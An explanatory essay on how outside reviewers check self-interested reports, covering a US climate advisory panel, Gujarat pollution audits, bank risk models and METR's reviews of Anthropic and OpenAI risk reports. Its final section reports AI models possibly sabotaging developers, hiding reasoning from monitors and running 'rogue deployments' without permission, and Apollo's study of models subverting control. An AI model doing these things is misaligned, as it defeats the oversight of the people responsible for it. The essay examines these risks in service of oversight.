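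By December the government had stopped contesting that it had broken the law, and Judge Young ordered it to hand over the group's records, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. On 30 January 2026 he declared the violations "established as a matter of law". The government had violated requirements for open meetings, open records and fair balance, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

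The judgment does not address whether the group's science was right. It is also weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because the Energy Department had not denied that the group lacked a balance of viewpoints, so Young did not have to weigh evidence on how one-sided it was. He was satisfied that releasing the records had repaired the harm caused by withholding them, and he refused to stop the department from using the report. No appeal appears in the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, where the latest entry is the January judgment, or in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's timeline, which runs to April 2026.

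### The emails and the final rule

Guillén and Chemnick reported in *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* (2026) that the released emails showed the task of Wright's group was to give the EPA a scientific record to support its repeal. This matters more than the members' known opinions because it means the decision the report was supposed to inform had largely been made in advance. The emails also showed that someone had advised members to use private accounts to limit public scrutiny, according to *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal*.

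According to Inside Climate News, the EPA denied any dealings with the group. That could be true if the Energy Department handled all the contact. Young dismissed the EPA from the lawsuit because he found no persuasive evidence that it had broken the advisory committee law.

In its proposal, the EPA had relied on the group to argue that the science was too uncertain to support the 2009 finding. The agency dropped that argument in the final repeal, announced on 12 February 2026. In a footnote, it said it was not relying on the group's report "for any aspect of this final action" because of concerns raised in public comments. It argued instead that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicle emissions in response to global climate change, and that doing so would have no material effect on the dangers identified in 2009.

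The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* suggests that scientific opposition and the court ruling had made the scientific argument too risky to defend. If so, the protections kept a poor assessment out of the official justification, but they didn't stop the EPA from repealing the finding.

States, cities and campaign groups are challenging the repeal in a federal appeals court in Washington. In July 2026 many of them asked the court to pause the case. They argued that the EPA had replaced the group's draft with a new analysis, using previously undisclosed methods, to show that regulating vehicles would be futile. Menton (2026) quotes the request in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* and dismisses it as trivial. By mid-August the court had set no timetable for the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?,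 a website that opposes most climate regulation.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A red team can consist of people who really disagree or people told to pretend they do. In laboratory comparisons, people assigned to play devil's advocate mainly led others to think of more support for the view they already held, while sincere dissenters did more to make them consider alternatives. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth explains why she thinks role-playing doesn't work. One likely reason is that listeners can easily dismiss an objection when they know the speaker has to make it.

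Pipes and the five researchers on Wright's panel appear to have believed what they argued, so both panels had this advantage. It didn't protect either panel from its sponsor, because a sponsor who wants a particular answer can usually find people who sincerely hold it. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 experts in a field hold a minority view. A panel of five drawn at random would consist entirely of those people about once in 58 million draws, but a sponsor who knows who they are could invite five of them. Their agreement would then be no evidence for their view, even though each of them was sincere.

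The laboratory research also involved small groups working on set problems, not experts appointed by someone with a stake in the outcome. The research is a good reason to prefer real dissenters to people playing the part, but it doesn't justify letting an interested party choose the dissenters.

### What makes a red team useful

Someone without a stake in the answer should choose the critics. The Senate committee recommended panels with a broad range of views but, as Moynihan pointed out, such a panel may reproduce the consensus it is supposed to challenge. Another option is to appoint two panels, one to argue that an estimate is too low and one to argue that it is too high. In 1976 a second panel might have argued that economic weakness would limit Soviet military spending, which turned out to be closer to the truth. Garthoff similarly says that the country needed a more imaginative "Team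 C". With two panels, however, readers may settle on the midpoint even when one panel has much better evidence.

The people whose work is being criticized also need a fair chance to answer. Team B and the CIA worked separately for two months, exchanged drafts and met to argue on 5 November 1976. The CIA sent junior analysts to face generals, former officials and professors. Pipes remembered one analyst sitting with his mouth open, unable to answer a question. The meeting showed which side debated better, but that is weak evidence about Soviet missiles. Written replies would have been fairer, especially if the president had received them with Team B's report. Climate scientists did write lengthy replies to the Climate Working Group, but only after the EPA had used the group's work in its proposal.

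Red teams should make claims that someone can score later. Wallop complained that the Senate committee had refused to judge whether Team B or the CIA was right. He argued that the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy. That is the right test, though Team B did badly on it. Team B's forecast of 500 bombers by 1984 can be checked against a count, but the Climate Working Group's claim that warming "might be less damaging economically than commonly believed" gives no figure or date, so almost any outcome would be compatible with it.

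Scoring a panel's forecasts also has to have consequences for its members. Team B held its last meeting in December 1976, eight years before the date of its bomber forecast. By 1984, Pipes had served on Reagan's National Security Council staff. A sponsor could hold back part of a panel's fee until its forecasts can be scored, or at least publish each member's forecasting record before appointing them again.

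Open records let outsiders find out what a panel was for. Environmental groups obtained the Climate Working Group's emails in January 2026 and within days cited them in asking the EPA to withdraw its proposal (Bloomberg Law, *Green Group Moves to Quash Upcoming Endangerment Rule*, 2026). Team B had a better reason for secrecy, because its evidence came from spying, but the secrecy failed. The Boston Globe described the exercise in October 1976, before the team had finished, and in December newspapers reported the team's alarming conclusions without the evidence behind them. Pipes himself later called for a censored version of the report.

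A panel on AI and biological weapons would have similar reasons to keep some of its evidence secret. Its sponsor could still publish the members' names, their instructions, their correspondence with the sponsor and their dated forecasts, because none of these would help anyone make a weapon.

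## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and banks' own risk models

Researchers can measure manipulation directly when someone checks a report against the facts soon afterwards. They have done this for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat and for banks' forecasts of their own losses. In Gujarat, a package of reforms that changed who chose and paid the auditors removed most of the false reporting. Banks understated their risks even though regulators could compare each day's forecast with that day's result.

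### Auditors who worked for the polluter

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires an audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and report to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

The system had strong safeguards on paper. The board could strip auditors of their licence for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But an auditor who reported violations risked losing customers to a more lenient one. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper sampling at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

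Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform with the board's help. Their experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Starting in 2009, a random 233 of these plants spent two years under a reformed system, while the other 240 stayed in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

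- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

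### Readings just below the limit

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants in the ordinary system, without having warned the auditors that they might. The legal limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the ordinary system had reported 7% of plants as over the limit, but the colleges found that 59% were.

Most of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low readings. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too, but they did not.

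| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| The same, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| False passes (the difference between the last two rows) | 29% | 5% |

The reform cut false passes by about four-fifths, though some auditors still understated pollution. The improvement doesn't seem to come from better auditors, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems in the second year, and those firms reported more pollution at plants under the reformed one.

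Roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, which weakens the data because the dirtiest plants may have had the most reason not to file. However, the share that didn't file was similar in both groups, and the results on false passes barely changed when Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of plants that failed to file.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had not filed. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and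 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were mainly the dirtiest ones, which were most likely to be punished after an accurate audit. The board threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The owner of a plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to spend money on filters, even when the audit was accurate.

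### Which part of the reform mattered?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. But when pay for accuracy began at the start of 2010, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary group. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, though the researchers introduced it everywhere at once, so something else that changed at the same time could be responsible.

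Tentative evidence also suggests that the re-checks helped. When the colleges began to visit plants in the ordinary system, auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked became more accurate at other plants in that system.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, auditors could keep a higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the re-checks. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for sampling. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, so a regulator who copied only one part, such as the pooled funds that some people propose for AI assessors, could not count on the same result.

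Gujarat later adopted much of the scheme. According to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the study, the board approved the changes in 2012 and put them into practice in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, so officials can't steer a friendly auditor to a particular plant, and plants pay a fixed fee. These details come from *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. The case study gives no figures for the accuracy of audits since 2015. Such figures would be useful because the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people re-checking the audits might eventually collude with the auditors.

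### Back-testing a bank's forecasts

Banks must hold capital, which is shareholder funding that can absorb losses, and riskier banks must hold more. Large banks may use their own models to estimate the risk that market prices will move against their trading positions. The main estimate is *value-at-risk*. A 99% value-at-risk forecast is a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100.

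A bank that reports a lower value-at-risk needs less capital, so it has a reason to understate it. To discourage this, regulators use *back-testing*, which means counting "exceptions", or days on which losses were larger than the forecast. The Basel Committee, a body of banking regulators, sets the international standard. Under its *Internal models approach*, regulators count exceptions over 250 trading days and sort banks into three zones: green for up to four exceptions, amber for five to nine and red for ten or more.

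An accurate 99% forecast produces 2.5 exceptions on average, but the number varies by chance. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly *n* exceptions is

C(250, *n*) × 0.01ⁿ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ⁿ,

where C(250, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* days out of 250. The probability of no exceptions at all is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. Adding the probabilities for zero to four gives 89.2%, and including five gives 95.9%. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* starts the amber zone at the first number where this running total reaches 95%, which is five. The red zone starts where it reaches 99.99%, which is ten.

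The Committee's figures also show how often each zone would catch an inaccurate model:

| Share of days on which losses exceed the forecast | Average exceptions in 250 days | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

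No single cut-off works well. With a cut-off of five exceptions, regulators would wrongly suspect about one accurate model in nine and miss 44% of models that produce exceptions twice as often as they should. The amber zone therefore serves as a warning, and the bank can offer evidence that its model is sound.

### A weak penalty

Regulators multiply a bank's reported risk by 1.5 in the green zone, by 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and by 2 in the red zone. Too many exceptions can therefore raise the requirement by at most a third, although regulators may also stop a bank in the red zone from using its model. The Committee chose the increases to bring capital back to roughly the level an accurate model would have required. They apply only from then on, so the bank keeps what it has already saved.

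Suppose a bank's true value-at-risk is $100 million but it reports $81 million. If its daily results follow a bell curve centred on zero, losses will exceed the reported figure on about 3% of days. For simplicity, assume required capital is the multiplier times the reported figure. While the bank is still in the green zone, it needs $121 million instead of $150 million. After a year of back-testing, its multiplier will average about 1.82, which raises the requirement to about $147 million. An honest bank would need about $153 million on average, because chance losses would sometimes raise its multiplier, so the dishonest bank would hold slightly less capital even after back-testing had probably caught it.

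This example leaves out the cost of closer supervision, and real trading losses are extreme more often than a bell curve implies. Still, it shows why a bank might choose to understate its risk. For trading risk, *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes a trade-off between lower capital requirements now and higher penalties later if regulators detect the understatement. A bank short of capital has more reason to take the lower requirements and hope that conditions improve before the penalty arrives.

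### When banks understate their trading risk

Banks do seem to behave this way. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) studied 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Their method relies on the idea that taking more risk should raise a bank's forecast loss but not its number of exceptions, the days when losses exceed the forecast. Losses should exceed an accurate 99% forecast on 1% of days, or about 0.63 times per quarter, regardless of what the bank trades.

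A drop of one standard deviation in a bank's ratio of capital to assets led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to understating value-at-risk by about 20%. The effect was largest when the financial system was under most strain. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, a one-standard-deviation difference in capital was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

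Banks that were short of capital might have had worse models. The researchers compared each bank with its own average, which rules out permanent differences in skill, and allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. Because skill can also change over time, they looked at banks near the amber zone. A bank that already expects to enter the zone has less to lose from further exceptions. Banks with four to eight exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer.

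That comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because only 24 of the quarterly observations fell in the group with four to eight exceptions. A bad model can also produce exceptions for several quarters in a row without anyone intending it. The link with capital is better evidence of manipulation. It was stronger for banks with large trading businesses, which had more to gain from understating their risk, and for banks whose share price had recently fallen, which would have found it harder to raise new capital.

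### Default estimates that set capital and those that don't

Banks also estimate the chance that a borrower will fail to repay. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examines what happened when Germany began in 2007 to let banks use these estimates to set their capital requirements. Regulators approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years only some of a bank's estimates affected its capital requirements.

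This let Behn and colleagues compare banks that lent to the same firm in the same year. Two banks would both estimate the firm's chance of default within the next 12 months, but only one bank's capital requirement would depend on its estimate. In the 2021 version of the study, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

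The low estimates were also wrong. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The pattern appeared every year until the data ended in 2012, including during the recovery, so an unexpected recession probably doesn't explain it. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, so they seem to have understood the risk when setting prices.

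Banks may have understated risk without anyone changing a number by hand. Estimates for existing borrowers did not drop when their loans moved to the new system, and the understatement was worst among new loans. Some banks had more than 100 models with thousands of adjustable settings, so a team could bias the results just by checking high estimates more closely than low ones. This would also fit the finding that the bias was greatest where a lower estimate saved the most capital.

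*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found a similar pattern among banks that had lent jointly to the same borrowers. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Their estimates also tracked loan prices less closely, which suggests they contained less information.

### Why Gujarat had more success

The auditors in Gujarat had a stake in the results only because the plants hired them, so the regulator could largely remove that stake by changing who hired them. A bank has a stake for as long as it runs the model that determines how much capital it must hold. The closest equivalent to the Gujarat reform would be to have outsiders estimate the risks, but they would know less about the bank's positions and borrowers.

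The checks in Gujarat were also easier to interpret than checks on banks' models. If an auditor reports 140 milligrams of soot and a second measurement ten days later is 300, the first reading is probably false. One day of unexpectedly large trading losses is almost no evidence of dishonesty, and regulators may need a year of results to tell a dishonest bank from an unlucky one. Checking predictions of loan defaults takes even longer. Back-testing of default models usually happens alongside slow inspections of individual banks, and regulators rarely publish the results, according to *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a European Banking Authority staff paper.

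The size of the reward also mattered because, as the theory of payment for accuracy predicts, a penalty has to be large relative to the stake. In Gujarat, the gap between the best and worst pay was 17,500 rupees per audit, almost three-quarters of what plants normally paid for one. For the banks in Begley and colleagues' sample, the capital requirement for trading risk averaged $1.7 billion in 2008, so understating risk even slightly could free a large sum.

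The comparison is limited because nobody has tested the Gujarat reform on banks. The bank studies also had to rely on differences that arose without an experiment, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Gujarat results, which came from random assignment. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which sets a minimum amount of capital relative to a bank's total assets. A bank can't lower that requirement by adjusting its risk estimates. But a safe loan then needs as much capital as a risky one, which gives banks a reason to prefer risky loans that pay more.

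### Harms that seldom happen

A regulator can check a bank's daily forecasts against 250 outcomes a year, but can check an AI developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that year against only one. Suppose the developer estimates 0.1%. The chance of ten years passing without a catastrophe is 99% if that estimate is right, and about 90% if the true figure is 1%. A regulator who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should therefore still give the higher one a 48% chance after ten years without a catastrophe.

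Combining the records of 25 developers would give 250 yearly results in a decade, but the results would not be independent. The banks' exceptions came in clusters. They averaged 0.09 per quarter from 2002 to 2006, far below the expected 0.63, and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. A regulator who looked only at the first five years would have concluded that banks were too cautious.

For rare harms, regulators therefore have more to gain from checking existing evidence than from waiting for outcomes. They could have outsiders repeat a random fifth of a developer's reported safety tests without warning. If the developer had falsified five results, the chance of selecting at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. These checks would not reveal tests that the developer ran but never reported. The soot readings in Gujarat measured the harm that the regulator wanted to limit, whereas a safety test gives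 only indirect evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. A developer could therefore report every test accurately and still greatly underestimate that risk.

Regulators can look for bias in the conclusion by asking several assessors with different stakes to estimate the same risk from the same evidence. The comparison of German banks worked this way, and the gap between their estimates was visible before any borrower defaulted. If assessors who depend on developers consistently gave lower risk estimates than those who don't, a regulator would have reason to suspect bias, although the gap alone wouldn't show which group was more accurate. The method requires the developer to give every assessor the same evidence.

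## AI developers' risk reports and the outsiders who check them

A *risk report* is an AI developer's own argument about how much danger its models pose. Like a bank that models its own losses, the developer knows more than anyone else and usually gains from a low figure. Regulators can compare the bank's figure with a year of daily results, but they have no such record for the developer's. The main outside reviewer of Anthropic's reports is METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR lists five reviews of these reports, published between October 2025 and November 2026. Over that period, it saw more of the company's evidence, and its disagreements became more serious.

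### The 2025 pilot

In its first report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It used "sabotage" to mean harmful actions that a model takes on its own, because its goals differ from those its developers intended, and that help cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model corrupting the training data of its successors. It relied mainly on three claims about Opus 4: the model often failed at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

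Much of the evidence behind METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was not public. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its own teams, and sample data from its tests. METR also interviewed key employees, asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report, and had Anthropic fill in a checklist of assumptions that the argument depended on. METR could not publish the checklist answers.

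METR agreed that the risk was low. But it thought Anthropic was too confident about detecting bad intentions, because a model might pursue misaligned goals almost by instinct, without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4 and didn't think it made sabotage a significant risk.

The review improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor, some of them new. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also told readers more about the information it had redacted on how its models differ. METR compared the redacted report with the full one and stated publicly that the redactions were small, were each marked in the text by Anthropic, and struck a reasonable balance between commercial secrecy and openness.

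This arrangement might not hold up in a serious dispute. Opus 4 was too limited to do much damage, so Anthropic lost nothing by letting METR publish its conclusions.

### Asking the staff

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, like any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its own employees used the model. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim.

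METR thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk. Too few people took part, the answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Small surveys often miss rare experiences. If one employee in ten had seen the model do a researcher's whole job, a survey of 15 people would have about a 21% chance of including none of them.

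Employees may also misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR's earlier research had suggested. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier findings. Employees who overestimate AI's help would make automated research look closer than it is, whereas the opposite error would have suited Anthropic in February. But employees who know what a survey is for and own shares in the company have a motive to understate AI's help.

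METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that was not in Anthropic's report. By May it had results from its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had therefore reached the right conclusion without enough evidence in its report, and some of the evidence METR relied on became available only after the model was in public use.

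METR published two versions of this review. One assesses the report as METR first received it, and the other covers the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) had done the same in March for a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR recommends that readers of this review use the original version, which keeps the first draft's weaknesses on record. Without that record, a developer could submit a careless argument, let the reviewer repair it and publish the result as its own work.

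### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the period up to 15 July. The report is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had mastered its best tests.

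Anthropic also disclosed an embarrassing mistake. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations with its models. There were 133 million of these conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders would probably never have found this out themselves. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, took this one as moderately good news in *Anthropic Risk Report*, provided that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders can't check that, because they don't know what else the company has found.

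Anthropic also sets the standards it reports against, and had changed its threshold for automated AI research since February. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the new threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

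METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

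The public wording, "not yet", fitted the central estimate, but few readers would have guessed from it that the call was close. If the estimate is 1.97 and its error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is about a 46% chance that the true figure is above two. Anthropic had some reason to put the chance lower, but a published range would have shown readers that the call was close.

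In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning that should trigger before the danger is high.

Anthropic's public position changed in the same week. Cotra notes that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and was writing in a personal capacity, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's staff had been working at Anthropic since August, so they may have influenced the new wording, but the company had its own data and could have arrived at it without their help.

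### A verdict without its evidence

METR published its reasons separately in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks on the work, from 12 August to 29 October, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the other evidence, which included test results for unreleased models, staffing data, staff surveys and the computing power used for training. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

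Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

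Opinions from Anthropic's staff were again hard to use as evidence. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even an exact figure would not mean that the models improved 12 times faster. If half of a project's time is spent on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for training runs, the whole project goes only about 1.85 times as fast.

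Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

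The redactions matter a lot because the public evidence is compatible with almost no acceleration. Only readers who trust METR have much reason to move their estimates towards two. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants Congress to demand the full report. Legislators could then check METR's reasoning without giving Anthropic's methods to its competitors.

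### The terms of access

Anthropic's control over what METR published loosened during the autumn. On 1 September METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had been able to edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed on 20 October that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. For the November assessment, Anthropic could cut non-public information, but METR could tell readers if it did. A veto matters even when a company doesn't use it, because readers of a favourable review can't tell whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

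An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to that of an employee. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff such access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. On 16 November, OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Both companies, along with Google and Meta, had already taken part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May.

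| | Four companies, May 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | METR ran the exercise and companies volunteered | Anthropic gave access to six METR staff | OpenAI chose four organisations and must approve the staff Transluce sends |
| Access | Each company's most capable internal models, their raw reasoning and other non-public information | Close to an employee's | Selected models, tests and records, depending on the project |
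| Company's power over publication | Could redact its own non-public information; no veto | Can require narrow redactions; no veto | Can request redactions and delays |
| Disclosure of redactions | Only where METR thought them highly relevant to its conclusions | METR disclosed them in its November assessment | Transluce and Apollo can say how redactions affected their conclusions |

In the four-company report, METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made these deployments hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report, but any of them could have withdrawn from the exercise without public disclosure, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

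METR acknowledged that it challenged relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies because it depends on good relations with them. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A reader commented under the post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The auditors in Gujarat had a similar problem because the plants paid them, whereas METR depends on developers for access to their models and staff.

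Money plays a smaller part. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace but pays Transluce and its staff nothing.

OpenAI's restrictions are tighter in other ways. Transluce has six weeks to examine how well the company's tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, which may be the most capable ones. It can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI granted and refused. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see the unpublished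 results.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

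These terms fall short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers share the complaint. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks Goodfire's work looks more like a contractor's, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire is said to have refused, which is a good sign, but the prospect of such an offer could give any assessor a far larger financial stake than its fee.

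### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators learn much of what they know from a company's staff, who may worry about the consequences of talking. At the start of October 2026, it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact for it.

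OpenAI and the researchers it fired disagree about the reason. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct that violated its rules on handling information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked for it to be removed. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

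OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, or embedded evaluation would be impossible. But a company could also describe an inconvenient conversation with an evaluator as a leak. In their public letter, the three researchers denied leaking to the press and any foul play in their dealings with METR.

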